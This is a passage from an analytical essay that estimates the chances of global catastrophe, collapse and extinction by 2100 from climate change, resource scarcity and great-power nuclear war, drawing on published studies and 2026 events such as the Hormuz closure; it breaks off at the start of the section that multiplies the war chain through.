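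**Other tipping points.** A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself. Kemp reports an assessment that found six of 16 such parts likely to tip at 1.5–2°C of warming, including low-latitude coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Reefs can die within decades, but ice sheets take centuries or millennia to melt. Crossing one tipping point could also trigger others, which researchers call a tipping cascade.

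The most extreme possibility is the loss of the low cloud decks that shade the subtropical oceans. In one simple model, this happened at around 1,200 ppm of CO₂ and added about 8°C of warming. That concentration is twice what an intermediate emissions path would reach by 2100.

**A sudden end to artificial cooling.** Bach mentioned cooling the planet with aerosols as one remedy. Kemp thinks this would improve the typical outcome but make the extreme one worse. The particles would offset the warming without removing the gases that cause it. If a nuclear war or a pandemic then stopped the aircraft that spread them, decades of warming would arrive within a few years, when people were least able to cope.

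### The case that researchers have neglected the extremes

In *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers should investigate whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They did not estimate how likely this was, and complained that nobody had done the research needed for an estimate, even though sensible risk management pays particular attention to the worst plausible cases.

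To support the complaint, Kemp cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which more than 60% of the IPCC authors surveyed expected warming of at least 3°C by the end of the century. Kemp contrasts this with the IPCC's assessment reports, where fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise refer to 3°C or above, and each new report has covered extreme warming less than the last.

*Climate Endgame* gives an example of what such research might examine. About 30 million people today live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. If emissions and population both grow quickly, two billion people could live in such heat by 2070, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons. Climate models can estimate how many people will experience these conditions but not how their governments will respond.

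Kemp sees the main danger as damage that spreads through already fragile societies. The Mayan city-state of Caracol survived one drought with few signs of trouble, but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was also suffering from war and inequality. A forecast based on rainfall alone would not have predicted these different outcomes. Kemp also notes that many past societies survived serious climate shocks.

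### The case that extinction is very unlikely

The researcher John Halstead reached a much more reassuring conclusion in his 2022 report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*. He built several models of the direct risk of extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

Climate change would cause extinction only if it killed everyone, including people in places that are cold today. Even warming that made much of the tropics unbearable would leave Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia habitable, and parts of them would be easier to farm than now. The survivors could still face dreadful conditions. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira has described simulations in which people burned all available fossil fuels. In these, the planet warmed by about 10°C and melting ice sheets raised the sea by 60 metres, but Earth did not become anything like Venus.

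In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He has since said that the risk is lower than it looked then, for two reasons. The highest emissions path, on which many of the direst predictions depend, no longer looks realistic, and the IPCC has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity and now gives a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. Ord points out that people reduced the danger by cutting expected emissions, whereas the research on sensitivity showed that the danger had always been smaller than they feared.

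### How well each side answers the other

Kemp finds the assessments by Ord and William MacAskill, another philosopher, the least convincing of those he reviews. He objects to Ord's definition of existential risk, which is based on humanity's potential. He also doubts that anyone can rule out very high emissions. Cumulative emissions had tracked the highest path more closely than any other, and one study found a more than 35% chance that emissions would exceed that path if the economy grew quickly. Warming could also make forests and soils release more carbon even if people emitted less.

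Ord has the stronger argument about emissions. Different emissions paths are similar in their early years, so past emissions are weak evidence of which path the world will follow to 2100. Emissions growth has since slowed, and Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all of the growth in global electricity demand in 2025. His argument about climate sensitivity is now weaker, because Gyuleva's results suggest that the hottest models deserve more weight.

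Kemp's best reply to Halstead is that climate change could do its worst damage indirectly. A model of heat deaths leaves out, for example, the deaths that would follow if three failed harvests brought down a government and the region's food trade collapsed as a result. But most indirect routes to extinction need something else to kill the survivors, such as a war or an engineered disease. Those dangers need their own estimates, and an analyst who counts them in full under climate change may count them twice. Kemp makes a good case that collapse deserves more study, but gives much less reason to think it would leave no survivors.

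Many people treat severe harm as though it were extinction. Kemp himself notes that academic papers have called warming an "existential threat" or "beyond catastrophic" without explaining how it would cause mass death. The 83 million deaths in Bressler's estimate would be one of the worst disasters in history, but about 99% of humanity would survive.

The IPCC has never directly assessed whether climate change could cause human extinction. People sometimes cite the absence of extinction from its list of risks as reassurance, but without such an assessment the omission is very little evidence either way. The geographical and biological arguments against extinction are much better evidence.

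### Estimates for 2100

The chance of a global catastrophe depends heavily on how likely extreme warming is. On current policies, 4°C by 2100 lies just beyond the top of Climate Action Tracker's range, even after adding Gyuleva's 25% to future warming. A chance of 2–10% seems reasonable. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 5–20% chance of happening if warming passes 4°C and a 0.1–1% chance if it does not. Taking the low figures together, and then the high ones:

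- Low: (0.02 × 0.05) + (0.98 × 0.001) = about 0.2%
- High: (0.10 × 0.20) + (0.90 × 0.01) = about 2.9%

If 10–30% of these catastrophes led to civilisational collapse, the chance of collapse would be about 0.02–0.9%.

Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for extinction from climate change covers all time, so a reasonable low estimate for this century is a tenth of that, or 1 in 1 million. Ord's original estimate of 1 in 1,000 included permanent collapse as well as extinction, so a generous high estimate for extinction alone is a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000.

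| Outcome by 2100 | Rough chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warming above 4°C | 2–10% | Mostly climate models, with judgement about how far to trust them |
| Global catastrophe | 0.2–3% | Models for the warming, judgement for the deaths |
| Civilisational collapse | 0.02–0.9% | Almost entirely judgement |
| Extinction | 0.0001–0.01% | Judgement, with some support from physical limits |

These estimates leave out wars that warming might help to cause. The high estimate depends most on the assumed 5–20% chance of catastrophe above 4°C, which climate models cannot provide. A reader who thinks modern societies are as fragile as Caracol was in its second drought could reasonably choose 50%, which would raise the estimated chance of a global catastrophe to about 6%.

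## Estimating the risk from resource scarcity

People use "scarcity" for three different problems. Physical depletion means too little of a resource remains to meet demand. Rising extraction cost means plenty remains, but in deeper, thinner or more remote deposits that take more labour, machinery and energy to exploit. A political shortage happens when a government or an army cuts people off from a resource that producers could otherwise supply.

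Each problem needs its own kind of estimate. For depletion, analysts compare the remaining stock with future demand. For rising cost, they need to know how much of the world's labour and capital goes into extraction, and whether better technology can hold that share down. For political shortages, they estimate how often one happens, how long it lasts and how much of the gap stockpiles and substitutes can fill. Confusing the three leads to bad forecasts, such as predicting that the world will run out of gas because a blockade has doubled the price.

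### Why "years of supply left" misleads

The simplest forecast of depletion divides known reserves by yearly use. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) calls the result the static reserve index. For chromium, the index was 420 years, because known reserves were 775 million tonnes and miners extracted about 1.85 million tonnes a year.

One fault of this index is that use tends to grow. If use grows at a steady rate r, reserves with a static index of s years will last for:

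ln(rs + 1) / r years

Chromium use was growing by 2.6% a year, so the reserves would last only 95 years. Even reserves five times as large would last only 154 years.

The index also leaves out future additions to reserves, an error in the other direction that has mattered more since 1970. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can exploit profitably with current technology and at current prices. Companies have little reason to pay for exploration decades before they need the ore, so they keep adding to their reserves as they use them up.

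| Resource | Years of supply in 1970 | When five times the 1970 reserves would run out, with growing use | Years of supply now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 36 | 2018 | about 43 |
| Oil | 31 | 2020 | about 47 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 2019 | about 46 |
| Silver | 16 | 2012 | about 23 |

The last column uses recent estimates from BP and the US Geological Survey. All four dates have passed, yet each resource has more years of supply than it had in 1970. Companies found more of each, and use grew more slowly than the book assumed.

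### How World3 produces a collapse

Meadows and her colleagues knew that simple division was too crude, so they built a computer model called World3. It follows five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital (such as factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as a single country and all nonrenewable resources as a single stock.

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories. Other loops hold growth back. Machines wear out, and when there is less food per person, more people die. In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how people behave, these loops produce a collapse in five steps:

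1. Population and industry grow exponentially. In 1970 about 95% of the resources available in 1900 are still there, but the stock then falls quickly.
2. As the best deposits run out, each tonne takes more capital to extract.
3. This leaves less capital to invest in new factories.
4. Investment falls behind wear and tear, so industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals lose the fertiliser, fuel and equipment they depend on.
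5. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

Delays turn a slowdown into a collapse. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take 20 years to cause visible harm. Suppose the use of a resource doubles every 20 years, and society needs 20 years to respond to a shortage. People then use about as much in each 20-year period as in all of history before it. If they notice the problem when half the stock is gone, they will have used the other half before their response takes effect.

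When the researchers doubled the stock of resources in the model, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they added recycling and strict pollution control, food ran short. Each time, growth continued until it reached another limit, and the model stabilised only when people also chose to limit population and industry.

The Club of Rome report presents these runs as types of behaviour, not predictions. The model leaves out wars and epidemics. The report also cautions against relying on the model after decline begins, because people in a shrinking economy would behave differently.

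### How well World3 fits the data

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared ten variables, including population, food and pollution, with four World3 scenarios. She counted how many variables each scenario matched most closely, including ties.

| Scenario | Outcome | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual with double the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
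| Exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Fast progress and a deliberate limit on growth | Stability | 3 |

The data lay close to all four scenarios for nearly every variable except pollution. This is good evidence that World3 describes growth in the twentieth century fairly well, but weak evidence of a coming collapse. As Herrington points out, the scenarios often barely diverge before 2020, so a world heading for collapse would have produced much the same data as one heading for stability.

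In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) varied 35 parameters of the World3 model to bring it closer to about 50 years of data, which reduced the overall error by 18%. In the adjusted model, resource depletion still causes a collapse, which begins between 2024 and 2030.

There are good reasons to doubt those dates. Nebel and colleagues measured resources by the amount of fossil fuel people burn each year, which reveals little about how much is left. When they started their program with twice the resources, it arrived at a larger stock and fitted the data slightly better, so the data do not determine the quantity that causes the collapse. The best fit also puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, which suggests that the program fitted the data at the expense of realism. Nebel and colleagues also warn against relying on the timing of the peak.

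The energy shortages of 2026 fall within the predicted period, but they do not confirm the prediction, because a war caused them and World3 does not model war.

### Prices, substitutes and the Simon–Ehrlich wager

Economists objected that World3 had no proper price mechanism. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. Users then waste less of it and recycle more, companies look for new deposits, and engineers look for substitutes. Glass fibre, for example, has replaced copper in many telephone networks. The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human inventiveness would keep overcoming shortages in this way.

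In 1980 Simon had offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to outrun resources, accepted and chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The basket lost about 58% of its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

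Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examined prices for the same metals since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the possible ten-year bets. The published version (Kiel et al., 2010) puts Simon's share of wins at 38.4% and ranks 1980–1990 among the 15 worst decades for metal prices. Prices rose most in the decade from 1998 to 2008.

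Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* replies that the five metals became much cheaper between 1900 and 2019 when measured in hours of work. This doesn't show that mining became easier, since rising wages make most things cheaper by that measure. But it does count against World3's standard run, where extraction takes an ever larger share of the economy. If an hour's work buys more copper than it used to, copper scarcity is not yet severely limiting industry.

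Prices are a poor guide to the scarcity of resources that nobody owns or sells. Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including cropland per person, fish catches and tropical forest. Simon declined, and would have lost on 11 of them. He objected that the trends measured human welfare only indirectly, and that welfare could improve while the trends worsened. His objection is fair for cropland, because farmers can grow more on less land, but it is less reassuring for a fishery that has collapsed.

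### The main resources

The world is unlikely to run out of oil or gas this century, and solar power and electric cars are reducing the need for both. Rising cost is a more realistic concern, because new oil increasingly comes from deep water and shale. Analysts measure this with the energy return, which is the energy a fuel supplies divided by the energy used to obtain it. A return of 20 leaves 95% of the energy for other uses, a return of 10 leaves 90%, and a return of 5 leaves 80%. Society can therefore absorb a large fall in the energy return before the losses become severe.

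**Phosphorus.** Crops cannot grow without phosphorus. The US Geological Survey estimates reserves of about 74 billion tonnes of phosphate rock, enough for roughly 300 years at current rates. Farmers can also recover phosphorus from manure and sewage, because using it does not destroy it. But about two thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so politics could cause a shortage long before the reserves run out.

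**Fresh water.** Rain renews most fresh water, so "years left" makes sense only for aquifers that refill very slowly. People withdraw around 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, about 70% of it for farming. Shortages are regional, and Hassabis hopes cheap energy and desalination will end them. Desalinated water costs roughly 40 to 50 cents per cubic metre even at the cheapest plants. A city can afford that, but a kilogram of wheat takes at least a cubic metre of water to grow and sells for about 20 to 25 cents. Until desalination becomes far cheaper, dry countries will do better to import grain.

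**Soil.** Erosion could ruin farming in some regions by 2100, but it is too slow and uneven to cause a sudden worldwide famine. In 2020 Daniel Evans and colleagues studied erosion at sites around the world and found that more than 90% of conventionally farmed soils were thinning. At 16% of the sites, the topsoil would last less than a century. Cover crops and less ploughing can slow the loss considerably. No good study supports the claim, sometimes made by campaigners, that the world has only 60 harvests left.

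Critical minerals are those that important industries need and cannot easily get elsewhere if a supplier fails. Known reserves of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, would last more than 200 years at current rates. Manufacturers have still run short of them because one country dominates refining.

### Shortages caused by politics and war

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Within weeks, Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago because it didn't have enough magnets.

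China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them under a deal between Presidents Xi and Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension by two months on 9 November 2026. The licences from April 2025 are still in force. According to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China has also suspended until 27 January 2027 its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but not its ban on sales to the American military.

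Controls like these can halt production at a factory, but they are unlikely to starve anyone. They also encourage other countries to build refineries, though that takes years.

The war with Iran caused a far more dangerous shortage. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a third of its traded urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, according to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). The disruption cut the affected natural gas exports by 95%.

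Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026) records how the shortage developed. Attacks put about 17% of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas out of action for three to five years. Rich countries released a record 400 million barrels from their oil stocks, enough to replace about 20 days of normal traffic through the strait. In June a short-lived agreement brought oil back to its pre-war price, which shows how quickly a shortage with political causes can ease. Fighting resumed in July, and in September drones shut the pipeline that Saudi Arabia was using to bypass the strait. The price of European gas had more than doubled by October, and by late November oil cost about $93 a barrel, 28% more than before the war.

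Fertiliser matters most for the risk of mass death, since about half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen. IFDC's *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026), a bulletin from an organisation that works on fertiliser supply, calls the next fertiliser crisis "inevitable", but such a crisis could still fall far short of a global catastrophe. Only about 30% of urea is traded internationally, so losing a third of that trade would remove about 10% of the world's urea, or 5–6% of its nitrogen fertiliser. Gas shortages also force some fertiliser plants elsewhere to close, which makes the total loss larger. Even so, farmers who use 10% less nitrogen usually lose much less than 10% of their crop. The poorest farmers and buyers suffer most, because they cannot pay the higher prices.

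### Whether depletion would make recovery harder

Scarcity could also matter after a collapse with some other cause. The first industrial societies had rich ores and coal near the surface. The first commercial oil well in the United States, drilled in 1859, was only 21 metres deep. Survivors would lack many of the easiest deposits because earlier generations had used them up.

Metals are the smaller problem. Copper miners today work ore that is often less than 1% copper, while the wiring in an abandoned building is almost pure copper. Ruined cities would be a better source of metal than any mine available in 1800.

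Survivors would find fuel harder to replace. They could not reach deep oil and gas with simple tools, although plenty of coal remains. A single opencast mine in Wyoming produces roughly as much coal each year as Britain did around 1850. But the best remaining deposits may be far from the survivors, who would also have to clear the rock above the coal. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil, but it requires large forests. Hydroelectric power would help those who knew how to build dams and generators.

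Depletion therefore probably lowers the chance of recovery a little. Suppose that survivors would recover 90% of the time with easily extracted fuels and 85% without them. If the chance of collapse this century were 2%, depletion would raise the chance of a permanent collapse from 0.2% to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but the size of the effect does depend on how likely collapse is.

### Estimates for 2100

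A reasonable estimate seems to be a 1–5% chance that resource depletion or rising costs will drive world industry into a long, deep decline by 2100. The World3 model shows how this could happen, but reserves and prices give little sign that it is under way. If 5–20% of such declines killed at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, the chance of a global catastrophe from resource scarcity would be 0.05–1%.

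Political shortages are much more common. If one as large as the Hormuz closure happened every 25 years on average, the world could expect about three more by 2100. To kill a tenth of humanity, such a shortage would have to last through several harvests and affect far more of the food supply than the Hormuz closure. Governments would also have to keep feeding about a third of all grain to animals and fail to share their stocks. If each shortage had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing that many people, together they would add 0.03–0.3 percentage points to the risk by 2100.

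The estimated chance of collapse in the table assumes, as for climate change, that 10–30% of global catastrophes lead to collapse. Extinction is very unlikely because shortages ease as demand falls. A famine that killed most people would leave each survivor with more land and metal.

| Outcome by 2100 | Rough chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Another shortage as large as the Hormuz closure | About 95% | Assumed rate of one every 25 years |
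| Global catastrophe | 0.08–1.3% | Judgement, with some support from reserves, prices and past shortages |
| Civilisational collapse | 0.008–0.4% | Almost entirely judgement |
| Extinction | Below 0.001% | Judgement; no known direct route |

These figures exclude wars that shortages might start and shortages that a great-power war would cause. The high estimates depend mostly on how much one trusts World3. Anyone who accepted the collapse that Nebel and colleagues found would replace the 1–5% with a figure near 100%, which would raise the chance of a global catastrophe to at least 5–20%.

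## Estimating the risk from war between great powers

Governments usually try to limit the harm from a drought or a shortage. In a war they set out to cause harm, and the great powers own nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons. A war between them could kill more people in a week than warming or scarcity would in decades, but most wars end long before that point. For a great-power war to end civilisation for good by the route that researchers have studied most, six things have to happen:

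1. A war begins between great powers.
2. At least one side uses nuclear weapons.
3. Many cities burn.
4. The smoke causes a famine that kills at least a tenth of humanity.
5. Civilisation collapses.
6. It never recovers.

Each step needs its own probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each of the six steps had a 50% chance, the chance of all six happening would be about 1.6%. Someone who concludes that civilisation is probably doomed because war is likely has considered only the first step and left out the other five.

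The steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. History is a fair guide to how often wars begin. But no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, so estimates of the later steps depend on physics, crop models and a good deal of judgement.

### How likely a great-power war is

Stephen Clare, who researches great-power conflict, puts the chance of such a war at about one in three over roughly 30 years and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable. He explains the estimate in *Great power conflict*, a guide published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

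Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years. Clare started from that rate, about 2% a year, which would make the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years about 80%. He thinks the rate may have fallen since 1945, so he lowered it and estimated a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100.

Clare then looked at forecasts from March 2023 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events. Forecasters gave a 20% chance of a third world war, with more than ten million deaths, before 2050. They also expected the next war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders by about 2048, though a formal declaration of war would be enough to count. Clare's estimate of one in three lies between these forecasts. He reached it largely through his own judgement, without a formula.

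Most wars begin because leaders choose them. In the case of the United States and China, Clare worries most about what political scientists call a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep to today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one, so its rival may prefer to fight now. War could also begin by accident. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot found his way out of Soviet airspace before the fighters met.

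### Whether the long peace shows that war has become rarer

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this "long peace" is part of a real decline in violence. Such a decline has plausible causes. Nuclear weapons make war between their owners close to suicidal. Democracies hardly ever fight each other, and the share of countries that are democracies has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, which gave countries more to lose from war.

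The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the idea in 2018 and describes his method in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

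Clauset then built artificial histories that kept each war's start date but gave it a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones, so no history had a built-in trend towards smaller wars. About 11% of them contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, when ten large wars began. About 62% contained a 64-year stretch at least as quiet as the real one after 1940, because long quiet periods are common when a few wars are enormous and most are small.

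He also estimated in the 2018 paper that the post-war pattern would have to last at least another 100–140 years before chance became a poor explanation for it, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, the time required would have been only a few decades shorter.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also concluded, in *Only the Dead* (2019), that the record is too short to show a decline in war. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites a finding by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically meaningful. It also quotes an earlier writer who thought war was dying out because his country had just gone nearly forty years without a war.

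Part of the disagreement is about how to measure war deaths. Pinker measures them as a share of the world's population, which has grown so fast that almost any steady death toll looks like a decline. Clauset counts deaths directly. He objects that Pinker's measure makes sense only if a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen proportionately more violent.

Clauset's result does not rule out a fall in the rate of war, and he accepts that there may have been one, though probably not a dramatic one. His test also covers all wars between states, most of which involve no more than one great power, while Pinker's case is strongest for the great powers.

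The long peace is some evidence, but weak, that the rate of great-power war has fallen. If the rate were still 2% a year, the chance of 80 years without such a war would be about 20%. If it had halved to 1%, the chance would be 45%. The peace therefore favours the lower rate by a little more than two to one. At 2% a year, it would take about 148 years for the chance of having had no war to fall to one in 20. The evidence is weaker still if the Korean War counts as a great-power war, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in it from 1950 to 1953.

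An annual rate of 1–2% seems reasonable, and Clare's one in three works out at 1.34%.

### How large wars become

The median war in Clauset's data killed about 7,900 people in battle. The average is about 334,000, because the Second World War alone killed 16.6 million in battle. Including civilians, it killed more than 60 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, with the average height unchanged, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

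For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the sizes fit a power law:

chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

A war ten times as large is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare, whereas a tenfold increase in human height is impossible. With an exponent this small, the average size of wars never settles, however many one observes, because the next huge war can always shift it.

Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Simple counting gives nearly the same answer. About 52 wars begin each century, and one war in 95 was that large, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (94/95)⁵², or 42%. The estimate depends heavily on a single war.

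Large wars usually do not start large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, fighting was about as likely to become ten or even 100 times deadlier as to become that much less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states carried a lasting risk of further escalation. The finding about wars between states is less secure, because the data included only 22 conflicts between states or beyond a state's borders. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a clash over an island would stay limited.

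Braumoeller extended the curve of war deaths to its limit and found that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. If there are 50 wars in a century, the chance that one of them does so is 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high, because it stretches the curve far beyond any recorded war and because leaders would have strong reasons to stop before everyone was dead. The same curve gives about a 4% chance of a war that kills 800 million people in battle by 2100. But it contains no information about the effects of nuclear weapons, so researchers have to model those directly.

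### The nuclear famine model

Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues published a detailed model of the resulting famine. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, then fed the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight into models of fisheries and four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat). They used the results to calculate how many people each country could feed in the second year, after the stored food had run out.

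| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Peak loss of crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | about 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | about 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the third a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the third, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, whereas the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. The bombs themselves would kill about 5% of humanity, so whether such a war passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe depends on how many people die in the famine.

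The death tolls assume that all international food trade stops and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. If countries shared food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops that animals now eat, everyone could survive the middle case. That would be hard for governments to arrange after a nuclear war. The model also leaves out new foods and hardier crops, which would save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

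### The dispute over soot

The famine depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the product of five quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share of soot that rises high enough

Halving any one of these factors halves the result. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, think earlier work put some of them much too high. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fireballs, fires and smoke from a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons, and found no nuclear winter. A group led by Michael Mills had found that a similar war would cause one. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the amount of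 soot and the type of fire that each group assumed.

Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos work assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped the simulation too early and ignored the heat that lifts smoke higher when water vapour condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and pointed out that their wind of 2.4 metres a second was gentle enough for a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides.

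They accepted that more work was needed on condensation, the most serious of the four objections. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that smoke from a firestorm needs the heat from condensation to reach the stratosphere, so a simulation of dry air would miss most of the effect.

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling and did not endorse either group. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to their effects on harvests, and called for different teams to run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do.

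Fuel is a good example of the problem. According to an old rule, a firestorm needs at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. One survey cited by the National Academies put American cities at 14–21 kilograms on average, while another gave 234–625 kilograms for city centres. The fires of the Second World War may also be a poor guide, because buildings and furnishings now contain different materials.

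The committee also thought that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal, and the largest war it proposed for future studies has 2,000 warheads. Xia's largest case has more than twice as many, all aimed at cities, so the headline figure of 5 billion deaths is close to a worst case. But in Xia's model, just 250 small warheads on cities would leave 926 million people without food, so a smaller war could still cause a global catastrophe if the model is right about soot.

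### Why even the worst famine might leave survivors

In Xia's largest case, about 1.4 billion people would have enough food, out of a 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. Most countries would lose more than three quarters of their people by the end of the second year. Australia would do far better, because wheat supplies much of its food and would grow there about as well as before. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. Neither is likely to be the main target of a war between northern powers, so both could keep their ports, power stations and universities running.

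People could also produce food in other ways. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets for the 150-million-tonne case from resilient foods, such as seaweed, which people can produce with little sunlight. The plan depends on how much industry and trade survive. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* makes the harsher assumption that New Zealand loses all its trade, and looks for the hardy crops that would best feed its people.

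A nuclear winter would cause extinction only if it also killed everyone in these places, and the cooling would begin to ease after the first few years. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. If a pandemic broke out among the survivors, for example, they would have few working laboratories.

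Collapse is much easier to imagine, because a famine on this scale could cause it even if Australia and New Zealand kept functioning. Their survival would matter most for recovery. Survivors who still had engineers, seed stocks and textbooks would be in a far better position than the people who first built an industrial society.

### Arsenals and flashpoints in 2026

Nine countries have roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Russia and the United States own nearly 90%. China has at least 600 and has been adding about 100 a year.

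New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the two countries had already stopped inspecting each other's forces. Both can now load stored warheads onto existing missiles without breaking any agreement.

More warheads would make the largest wars worse, but a few hundred could already cause a terrible famine if Xia is right. The loss of the treaty therefore probably matters more because each side now knows less about the other's weapons than because it allows larger arsenals. Generals who cannot check what a rival has are more likely to assume the worst in a crisis.

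Taiwan is the most dangerous flashpoint. China claims the island, and the United States wants to protect its reputation for defending its partners. Forecasts that 80,000 Hours collected in June 2023 put the chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17%. They put the chance of a war between the United States and Russia with at least 1,000 battle deaths at 20% before 2050. The most likely cause of a war with Russia is its invasion of Ukraine, during which Russian officials have repeatedly refused to rule out using nuclear weapons.

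The forecast chance of a war between China and India before 2035 was 19%. The two countries dispute a long border, where soldiers died in fighting in 2020. India also fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025. Pakistan is not a great power, so a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would fall outside the ranking claim unless it drew in China or the United States.

### Multiplying the chain through

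For the first step, a middle value of 50% by 2100 corresponds to about half the historical rate. The low value of 20% corresponds to a fall of about 85% from that rate, and the high value of 80% to almost no change.

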